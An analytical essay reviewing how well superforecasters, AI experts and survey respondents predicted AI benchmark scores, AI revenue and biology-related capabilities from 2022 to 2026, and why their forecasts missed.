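The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were very low. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, so they gave only a 5% chance to a higher score, although Minerva had already reached 50.3%. In his August 2023 review of the XPT forecasts, Steinhardt attributed this to their failure to predict Minerva, which Google announced close to the deadline for initial forecasts. He added that some may have run out of time. The AI experts' first forecasts were not nearly as low, but he thought this might just be because they had heard about Minerva in time.

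By October, the superforecasters had raised their 95th percentile for MATH by at least 34 points, to between 88.9% and 95%. This range is inferred from Steinhardt's comparison with Metaculus, whose median for 2024 was 88.9% in August 2023. Metaculus gave a 25% chance of a score above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, so that figure must be above the Metaculus median. It must also be below the AI experts' 95th percentile, which was 95%, because Metaculus gave a 15% chance of a score above that.

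Such a large change is striking because neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views on existential risk, the tournament's main subject, after four months of discussion (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). But anyone could look up Minerva's score, and no comparable fact could settle a dispute about extinction by 2100.

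At least one participant also learned from the earlier forecasters' miss. The written explanation cites the first MATH result of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress!" This was sound advice, but forecasters couldn't tell from it how much to raise their next forecast. In their final forecast, the superforecasters still gave the eventual record less than a 10% chance. By then they had had three months to learn about Minerva, so not having heard of it is a poor explanation for their final forecasts, though it explains their first ones well.

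### Steinhardt's early comparison

The 2024 questions had not resolved when Steinhardt wrote his review, so he used Metaculus's latest forecasts in place of the results. Metaculus's median forecast for MMLU in 2024 was 90.2%. It gave a 50% chance that the score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the AI experts' 95th percentile. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by the AI experts, the superforecasters and Hypermind.

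The comparison favoured Metaculus because its forecasters had an extra year of information, including GPT-4's scores. In July 2022, the Metaculus median for MATH in June 2024 was 83%, only 3 points above the AI experts' median. Steinhardt's median from about the same time, 80.7%, was even closer to the experts'.

Steinhardt differed from the AI experts mainly in the tail. His 95th percentile was 97.5%, compared with their 95%, and Metaculus gave only a 7% chance to a score above it. He attributed the difference to practice at calibration, since most novice forecasters make such intervals too narrow. The results didn't support this diagnosis in this case, because the scores on both tests fell within both XPT groups' 90% intervals, though the superforecasters' MMLU interval only just contained the result. He was right that the experts would do better than the superforecasters.

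### How much four related questions can show

Over many questions, the probabilities a calibrated forecaster gives to results at least as high as the actual ones should average about 50%. On these four questions, the superforecasters averaged 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less about one time in 1,000, and 24.6% or less about one time in 25.

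But the questions were linked, as they were in Steinhardt's contest. MATH and the Olympiad, for example, both test competition mathematics. If the four amounted to a single question, the chances would be about one in ten for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts. The true figures probably lie between these extremes. This is moderately strong evidence that the superforecasters were poorly calibrated, but only weak evidence that the experts were.

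The four questions may also be unrepresentative. The institute's averages cover only the three benchmarks and the Olympiad, but the 38 resolved questions included other indicators of AI progress.

The same objection applies to the experts' lead over the superforecasters. On all four questions, progress was faster than both groups expected, so whichever group forecast faster progress was bound to do better. The experts may have understood AI better, or they may just have been more optimistic about technology. To tell which, the institute would need questions on which AI progress was slower than forecast.

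One possible test comes in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. On that question, the superforecasters will score slightly better than the experts if he doesn't say so and far worse if he does.

### Why the two groups were equally accurate overall

Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had almost identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

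The experts' advantage on AI is compatible with this result. The four AI outcomes make up about a tenth of the 38 questions, so a lead on them shrinks to about a tenth of its size in the overall average. The experts also made larger errors on climate technology, which offset some of their advantage on AI.

| Climate question, 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
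| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Both groups expected much more progress on these technologies than occurred, and the experts expected the most. The experts had also expected faster progress on AI, which made their AI forecasts more accurate. The AI and climate experts were largely different people, so this pattern need not reflect individual optimism. Specialists may tend to expect rapid change in their own subject, which would make them look well informed only when that change happens.

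The climate results are also evidence against the idea that forecasters underpredicted AI progress because they were generally reluctant to forecast rapid technological change. In the same tournament, with the same pay and format, their forecasts were too low for AI and too high for hydrogen and carbon capture.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, a forecast of no change and an extrapolation of the current trend. The institute says this is because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. But MATH scores rose quickly, so a forecast of no change from July 2022 would have been about 40 points too low by mid-2024, while the AI experts' median was about 10 points too low.

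Participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. The medians probably beat a forecast of no change, though the evidence is weak, and they did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median helps most when some forecasts are too high and others too low, because the errors offset each other, and much less when nearly everyone errs in the same direction, as most participants apparently did on the Olympiad.

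### Short-range accuracy and long-range risk

The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 12%. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and the various long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, so accuracy gave readers little reason to prefer either figure.

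This also weakens an argument that the first results had seemed to support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The institute was testing that skill as a possible early sign of reliability. But Hadshar explains that superforecasters scored higher on it because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and had often discussed forecasts with one another, so their higher scores may only show that they knew their colleagues' opinions.

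The experts' better results on the four AI outcomes don't show that their higher estimates of AI risk are right, because someone can correctly predict that AI will soon win a mathematics competition and still misjudge whether it will kill anyone.

### What participants blamed

In its summary of the grading, the institute reports how far the AI forecasts missed but does not say why. No superforecaster appears to have published an explanation of why their own AI forecasts missed since the results came out. Participants wrote most of the existing explanations in 2023, before the 2024 questions resolved, and mostly discussed AI risk and the tournament's format.

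Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, gave the most detailed account. Astral Codex Ten's blog post about the first results, *The Extinction Tournament*, quotes it at length. McCluskey reported that many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was "the same kind of hype" that had led to earlier disappointments. He found this understandable, because someone who followed AI through the news would have seen it overhyped for 75 years. But he thought the AI industry had quickly switched from overstating its progress to understating it, which industries rarely do. He couldn't get the sceptics to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

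McCluskey's main success was with someone who thought that how AI could ever understand cause and effect was a great mystery. He referred that person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the person came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected the person had similar doubts that never came up.

The teams' written summaries offer some support for his explanation. Hadshar's digest of them lists the poor record of past forecasts about advanced AI as one argument against its early arrival, and faster-than-predicted recent progress as one argument for it. Participants had to decide which of these lessons from history applied. However, these arguments concerned advanced AI, and a forecaster could expect high benchmark scores while doubting that they meant much.

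Many superforecasters may have done that. The tournament's original report found little or no difference between the 2030 benchmark forecasts of the groups most and least concerned about AI. If the sceptics had thought progress was mostly hype and would soon stall, their forecasts should have been lower. McCluskey took this finding to suggest that much of the disagreement was over whether high scores reflect general intelligence or only skill at narrow tasks. But high scores by 2030 would also leave little room below 100% for forecasts to differ, so the agreement is only modest evidence against his view that the sceptics suspected hype.

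### Expertise and effort

McCluskey also noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with, though he saw only a small fraction of the 169. The organisers had chosen experts by their publications and work history, and an expert on AI risk might not know how language models are trained. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, another participant made the same complaint about the other side, saying he thought most people who worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with serious criticism of their views.

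A biology expert wrote that on AI questions they "just went with what everyone else was predicting". If others did the same, the tournament collected fewer independent opinions than it had participants. The figures for AI domain experts should be less affected, because they exclude specialists in other subjects.

Recruiting more technical forecasters would not have been enough to prevent the underprediction. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that Samotsvety's members had deeper technical expertise than the XPT's superforecasters. Samotsvety had also underpredicted progress on MATH, at least before Minerva.

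The mix of people who finished the tournament may also have affected the comparison. According to readers of the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and about 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Concern about advanced AI is common in the effective altruism movement, so the experts' higher forecasts may partly reflect time spent among people who expected rapid AI progress, as well as technical knowledge.

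Several participants blamed the workload. One found a note recording that a single initial forecast, on a pandemic question, had taken about 90 minutes. At that rate, 59 questions would take almost 90 hours. Teammates often took more than a week to reply, and by then this participant had forgotten most of the details. Another thought written comments were too slow for a complicated subject and wanted to set up calls. One who believed the organisers had mistakenly counted him as a superforecaster said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion.

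McCluskey would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, but the organisers asked participants to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to cover more. According to the participant who criticised the AI-concerned side, the institute recognised the problem and ran a follow-up exercise on AI that gave people much more help finding the sources of their disagreements. That exercise was about AI risk, so it doesn't show whether more time would have improved benchmark forecasts.

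Lack of effort can explain why the forecasts were inaccurate, but on its own it doesn't explain why they were too low. It could if hurried forecasters stayed close to an old record, as the superforecasters' first MATH forecast suggests. But the same habit would have made their climate forecasts too cautious, and those forecasts were too optimistic.

Secrecy kept some information out of the tournament. The Hypermind participant who avoided the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's result was also in the XPT. Sharing what he knew could have let a team correct its forecast immediately, but he had good reason to keep it secret.

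### Forecasts of spending on AI

The participants' other forecasts suggest a cause that none of these accounts mentions. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with figures, including the cost of the most expensive training run, that the research group Epoch AI used in a model of when advanced AI will arrive.

| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | All experts |
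|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91.4% | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |

The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million. In mid-2023, Astral Codex Ten cited a leaked estimate of $63 million for GPT-4 alone, so the forecast was probably too low before 2024 began. The experts were much closer, as they were on the benchmarks. Both groups expected spending to grow far more slowly than Epoch AI did. Spending takes more than six years to double at 11% a year and less than two and a half years at 34%.

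A forecaster who expects developers to spend little will expect smaller models and less training data, and should therefore forecast lower scores. Underestimating spending could thus explain the underprediction, as a reader had suggested for the 2021 forecasts. If so, forecasters could correct for it by checking what the largest training runs cost and how fast that cost has been rising before forecasting any score.

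The only evidence for this explanation so far is that the groups erred in the same direction on spending and on benchmarks. The institute could test the connection because it has each participant's forecasts for both. If those who expected the least spending also forecast the lowest scores on MATH and MMLU, that would support the explanation. If the two sets of forecasts were unrelated, participants probably hadn't connected spending with scores, and correcting their spending estimates would have done little to improve their benchmark forecasts.

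## Forecasts for 2025 that came close or ran too high

At the end of 2024, many people were arguing about whether AI progress was about to stall. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran a survey asking for numerical forecasts for the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. Lifland is the forecaster who had badly missed the MATH result in the Hypermind contest. After 2025 ended, Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to grade the forecasts.

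### Who answered, and how they did

AI Digest found most of its respondents through X and its own newsletter. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The respondents already expected fast progress, so their results are weak evidence of how forecasters in general would have done.

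They forecast the best score on five benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems from Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.
- Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- OSWorld has about 360 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.
- FrontierMath has several hundred original mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days.
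- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. The code supplied at the start scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a system that improves on the expert scores above 1.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 |
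| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |

On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecasts missed by about 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 40. The errors still lean towards underprediction, since the medians were clearly too low for Cybench and OSWorld and clearly too high only for SWE-bench Verified.

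Some of these results are imprecise. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the result come from somewhat different tests. The RE-Bench result is the score of one Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low.

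### Why the Cybench forecast was too low

Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' written explanations and suggested two causes for the Cybench miss. Respondents had discussed how hard the tasks were but had not extended the existing trend. Many also expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because a high score would suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks and bring more scrutiny.

The explanation that respondents neglected trends meets all three criteria for a specific diagnosis. It names a cause, it could have been disproved if the written reasons had shown that respondents did extrapolate, and it offers a remedy, which is to extend the trend before thinking about difficulty. Epoch AI adds that it isn't clear how respondents turned "this is hard" into a number.

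Anyone with the responses could also test the explanation about secrecy by checking whether the people who mentioned it gave lower forecasts than the rest. The remedy would be to ask separately what score a model could reach and how likely it is that somebody publishes it. But Epoch AI offers both causes as a guess, and most respondents gave no reasons, so nobody knows how many of the 20 points either one explains.

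A mistake in the survey probably contributed too. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, which the organisers didn't know. The median respondent expected the odds of solving a task to roughly triple, taking the score from 35% to 62%. The same increase in odds from 45% would give a forecast of 71%, which would have almost halved the error. This assumes that respondents reasoned from the score they were given, and their written reasons could show how many did.

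### OpenAI's o3 and the FrontierMath forecast

About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%, and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. AI Digest updated the survey's starting figures, but some respondents still reasoned from the old ones.

Binksmith and colleagues did not accept the 71.7% as a record, because they understood it to be the best of five attempts and their rules allowed only one. A software engineer fixing a real bug can't use hidden tests to find out which of five attempts worked. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a statistical study from early 2025 covering SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench, deals with a related problem by making two sets of forecasts, one assuming little work on a model's tools and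 prompts and the other assuming a lot.

Early and late respondents differed most on FrontierMath. The median before the announcement was about 30 points below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10 points above it, which puts them near 10% and 50%. (Epoch AI writes "30%", but AI Digest reports that o3's 24% had already passed the early median, so the gap must be in percentage points.) The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right only because it fell between an early median that was too low and a late one that was too high.

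Much like the forecasters of MATH in 2021, the early respondents were working from a low score on a new test that few people had tried to beat, and the score was again a poor guide to what the next model could do. FrontierMath was less than two months old, and the 2% came from a preliminary evaluation with one trial per model.

The late respondents may have overshot partly because the 24% and the final 40.7% came from different evaluators. OpenAI reported the 24% itself, and it had commissioned the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI produced the 40.7%, and its own runs of o3 had scored at most 18.7%. A respondent who added a fixed gain to OpenAI's figure would have been about 5 points too high for that reason alone.

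The Epoch AI researcher who wrote up the grading had also forecast too high a score. In May 2025 this researcher expected the score to pass 50% comfortably, and in hindsight even 75% seemed a reasonable forecast, since about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. The researcher named two mistakes. The first was assuming that those levels separate the problems AI can solve from the ones it can't, when models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. Forecasters can check this explanation against the problems that models solved, and it gives them a reason to put less weight on the levels. The second mistake was reading too much into o3's sudden jump. This explanation is harder to apply, because forecasters still have to decide how much weight to give the next jump.

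### Why forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high

The respondents expected the best system to solve 88% of SWE-bench problems, and it solved 81%. Some had argued that models like o3 were especially suited to coding, and others had argued that companies were working hard to raise their scores on this test. Others pointed out that scores tend to climb quickly to the ceiling once they reach the steep part of the S-curve.

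Epoch AI thought all of these arguments were broadly right and was puzzled that the score hadn't ended closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because it estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, and the models it had tested had between them solved 87% of the set. The 87% figure is weaker evidence if models had seen some of the solutions in training, as one reader of another 2025 review suspected. Epoch AI concluded that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change much in response to this miss, which may have been chance.

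Other forecasters overshot by more. In February 2025, ten members of a Harvard student group on AI safety answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025). Their median forecast was 94.2%, and the middle half of their combined distribution ran from 90.5% to 96.9%. The result was 13 points below their median.

Metaculus also hosted the AI Digest questions. In November 2025 Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* showed forecasts that were too high on three of the five benchmarks:

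| Benchmark | Metaculus forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 90.2% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 73.9% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 72% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 59.8% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 1.22 | 1.13 |

The series had only 11 followers, so some of these forecasts may have been months old. Even so, overpredicting FrontierMath by 19 points is a large error, and in the opposite direction from the earlier forecasts for MATH and MMLU, which were too low.

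### Ajeya Cotra's review of her own forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, answered the survey on 13 December 2024 and later graded her forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. They were too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3 was announced about a week after she submitted her forecasts. She still ranked third among the survey's respondents, with smaller errors than most.

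Her large miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by 12. She forecast about $17 billion, and the actual figure was about $30.5 billion. The median survey respondent forecast $16 billion.

Cotra had misread the question as being about total revenue for 2025, which did come to about $17 billion, and at first she thought this explained her miss. Then she realised that it could hardly be the reason, because she must have made her forecast by multiplying the survey's starting figure, which was already annualised. Her best guess was that the starting figure was too low. The survey implied about $4.5 billion, but a friend who looked into it put the true number for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion.

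She had multiplied the outdated starting figure by about 3.8. Applying the same multiple to the corrected figure of $6.4 billion gives $24 billion, so the outdated figure explains a little over half of her error. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose almost fivefold in a year. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about the other respondents. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from the corrected figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

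Cotra thought she had made the opposite mistakes in earlier years, underestimating benchmarks and overestimating practical use, but she had no clear record of those predictions. The overprediction did not last. By February 2026, her new software engineering forecasts already seemed "much too conservative" to her.

### The benchmark forecasts in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. This detailed scenario, in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027, included numerical forecasts so that readers could compare its pace with actual progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

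Most of that figure is unrelated to benchmarks, because it also covers revenue, company valuations and computing power. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to keep it from dominating. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%.

The scenario made two forecasts of benchmark scores for mid-2025. It predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best score was 74.5%. Scores rose by only about a fifth of the predicted gain if measured from Lifland and Kokotajlo's starting point of 72%, but by nearly half if measured from about 65%, where the public leaderboard stood in April. The two starting points again differ because of how many attempts a system is allowed.

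Lifland and Kokotajlo call this progress "surprisingly slow" but don't explain it. A reader discussing *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), a review from that July, suggested a possible source of the error. Successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had gained about 3.5 points a month, from 33.4% in June 2024 to 72.7% in May 2025. A straight line through those scores reaches about 83% by the end of August. If *AI 2027* extended a similar line, that would explain why it missed the slowdown.

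*AI 2027* predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025. The best score was 45.2% in mid-July, when the review appeared. One of the scenario's writers replied that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August, though he had never made that clear, and agreed that the results pointed to somewhat slower progress. A more favourable review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, argues that the August forecasts came true only a few weeks late, in September. Its OSWorld evidence comes from a revised version of the test. Its claim about SWE-bench Verified doesn't hold under the rules of the AI Digest survey, by which the record was still only 80.9% at the end of December.

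The grading also covers the coding time horizon measured by the research organisation METR. This is the length of programming task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate, here 80%. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a typical path from the project's April 2025 model, so the model's forecast was almost exactly right. The curve that readers saw when the scenario was first published contained an error, and its forecast was much too fast, with actual progress at only 0.66 times its pace.

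### Were the intervals wide enough?

The AI Digest survey let people add an 80% credible interval to each forecast, and about a third did. The share of intervals that contained the result ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Over all five benchmarks it was 81%, almost exactly the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. On revenue it was only 58%. The overall benchmark figure is based on 684 intervals, but it is weaker evidence than that many independent forecasts would be, because everyone was forecasting the same five results. The OSWorld share may also have been calculated before that benchmark's score was corrected. Still, the lesson Lifland drew from 2022, that his tails were too short, doesn't seem to apply to this group's benchmark forecasts.

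Another survey from about the same time had very different results. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to give 90% intervals for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question asked what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) points out that the readers' overconfidence was visible before anyone knew the answer. Their intervals were so narrow and scattered that no single result could fall inside more than half of them, even though anyone could have entered 0 to 100 and been certain to include the answer. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's job and among people who thought it a fad. This can't show whether his readers' forecasts will turn out too high or too low, but it shows that the good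 coverage in the AI Digest survey was not typical of everyone interested in AI.

### What could explain the better showing

The respondents surely benefited from forecasting only 11 to 13 months ahead, but the Hypermind crowd forecast ten months ahead and still missed the first MATH result by 37.6 points. In the Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed, the benchmark forecasts with the shortest horizons were too low more often than those with longer horizons. A short horizon leaves less time for surprises, but a single new model can still cause one, as o3 did.

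Another possible explanation is that these respondents paid close attention to AI. They worked in the field or followed it, and they expected rapid change. The AI experts in the XPT had also done better than the superforecasters on benchmarks. Within the AI Digest survey, however, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others and scored very slightly worse, a difference well within chance. AI Digest also asked respondents how many years they had worked in AI, so it could check whether experience made a difference.

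Some respondents had clearly learned from earlier benchmarks that scores often rise quickly once they start to move. Applying this to SWE-bench Verified led them to forecast too high a score. On Cybench, many didn't extend the trend, though doing so would probably have helped. Expecting faster progress on every benchmark would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened the one for SWE-bench Verified.

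Forecast accuracy may have depended more on the state of the benchmarks than on the forecasters. By late 2024 several companies were competing on SWE-bench Verified, so its top score was a fair guide to what existing models could do. The top scores of 2% on FrontierMath and 6.9% on MATH in 2021 were poor guides. On this view, forecasters do reasonably well once developers have seriously attempted a benchmark, and badly before that. This explanation fits the cases so far, although Cybench and OSWorld lie somewhere in between. It would be easy to test by recording how many systems had attempted each benchmark when the forecasts closed.

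Luck played a part. If the survey had closed in mid-December, before o3 was announced, its median forecast for FrontierMath would have been about 10%, 30 points below the actual result. That would have been the largest miss in the survey and nearly as large as the crowd's first miss on MATH. The same people, with the same knowledge and almost the same forecast horizon, would have looked like another group that had underestimated AI.

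## Forecasts by experts and superforecasters overtaken in 2025 and 2026

AI Digest's survey drew people who followed AI closely and already expected it to advance quickly. In 2025 and 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the XPT, surveyed a wider range of people, including biologists, economists and superforecasters. Within months, AI systems reached some of the results that these forecasters had expected around 2030. Many of their other forecasts are for future dates, so an early result may show that a forecast was too low but not by how much.

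### A virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated when language models would acquire various abilities and how much each would raise the risk.

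One ability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting complicated laboratory procedures. Most participants did not expect a model to do this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, which had helped create the test, found that OpenAI's o3 could already do it in April 2025. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

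The median expert had estimated the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model matched the top team. An expert who still accepted both estimates would have had to raise her forecast fivefold after learning of o3's result.

The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that experts underestimated what current models could do. A forecaster could make that mistake and still be right about how fast AI improves. An organiser could check for it by asking participants to estimate today's best score as well as when models will reach a higher one. To correct it, the organiser could run the latest models on the test and show participants the results before they forecast.

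### A laboratory trial with the opposite result

But forecasters overestimated how much language models would help people do practical biology. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus by inserting DNA into cells. Active Site randomly assigned the novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models available in summer 2025.

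Before the results were in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of each group would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these median forecasts:

| Novices' resources | Superforecasters | Virologists | All 77 forecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
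| Internet only | 8% | 30% | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 16% | 40% | 27% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. There were about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. However, the result makes it unlikely that the benefit is as large as the forecasters expected.

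The virologists mostly erred by overestimating the novices. Their forecast for the group without language models was 23 points too high, and they expected the models to add only 10 points. An organiser who saw only their 40% forecast for the group with models might wrongly conclude that virologists greatly overrate AI.

In Active Site's trial, AI helped less than forecasters expected. Superforecasters did best because their forecasts were lower, just as experts did better on AI in the XPT because they were more optimistic. Neither result is good evidence that one group understands AI better, and Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between their groups are noisy.

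Prieto had considered the idea that AI advances surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its practical effects lag. The virology test and the trial fit this idea. Answering questions about a failed experiment requires much less than carrying out the experiment by hand.

Before learning the trial's results, the forecasters predicted that 27% of novices with the language models of 2025 would succeed. Afterward, they predicted 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030, even though the models would be stronger. A repeat may show whether they put too much weight on a single low figure, as forecasters had done with early scores on MATH and FrontierMath.

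### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began LEAP in June 2025 to collect regular forecasts about AI and find out whose prove accurate. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people working in the AI industry. It also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The institute sends them a new set of questions, called a wave, roughly every month. The tenth wave closed on 7 July 2026, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

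Panellists can explain their forecasts in writing, and they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves. Anyone studying why a forecast was wrong can check their conclusion against what panellists wrote at the time.

The panel's questions have strict resolution rules. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the wave closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this restriction did not count because Anthropic had already released both models, so the question remains open.

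### LiveCodeBench Pro

In the fourth wave (20 November to 20 December 2025), panellists forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. This benchmark takes its problems from programming contests and continually adds new ones so that models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. The paper that introduced it, *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), reported that without external tools the best model solved 53% of medium problems on its first attempt and none of the hard ones.

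The median expert expected the top AI score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey wave closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* said that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

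The 2026 question is still open, but the institute says it will resolve at 33% or higher, whatever models score on later sets of problems. The median forecast for 2026 will therefore be at least 19 points too low. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the record in 2030 would still be below a score GPT-5.2 has already reached. A quarter of the superforecasters, however, expected at least 60% by 2030.

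A reader objected that the jump was smaller than it looked. The set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the panel answered, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The reader concluded that GPT-5.2 had added just two problems to the total.

Despite this objection, the forecast was still too low, because the question was about the best single system, which had gone from solving one problem to solving five. But the objection suggests how the experts could have done better. A score of 14% is about two problems out of 15, fewer than existing models had already solved between them. Steinhardt started from a combined score of this kind when he forecast MMLU in 2022. Some of the combined successes may be lucky, but they help show what a slightly better model might do.

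With so few problems, luck can affect scores considerably. A system that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would get five or more out of 15 right about 5% of the time. If four such systems took the test and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is about 18%. Only the best score counts, and developers keep submitting models, so forecasters should expect the record to be somewhat higher than the best model's true ability. Even so, luck alone is unlikely to explain the 33%.

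The institute reported how far the forecasts missed but did not give a cause. It could look for a cause in the panellists' written explanations, for example by checking whether those who mentioned the 0% or the single solved problem gave the lowest forecasts.

### METR's time horizon

As scores approach 100% on one benchmark after another, forecasters have turned to measures with no maximum. One is METR's time horizon, which expresses task length in human working time and which the AI Futures Project had also forecast. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists three sources of tasks: short pieces of computer work, longer software engineering tasks, and the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench. METR runs each model about eight times on each task. It fits a curve to the success rates, which fall as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate.

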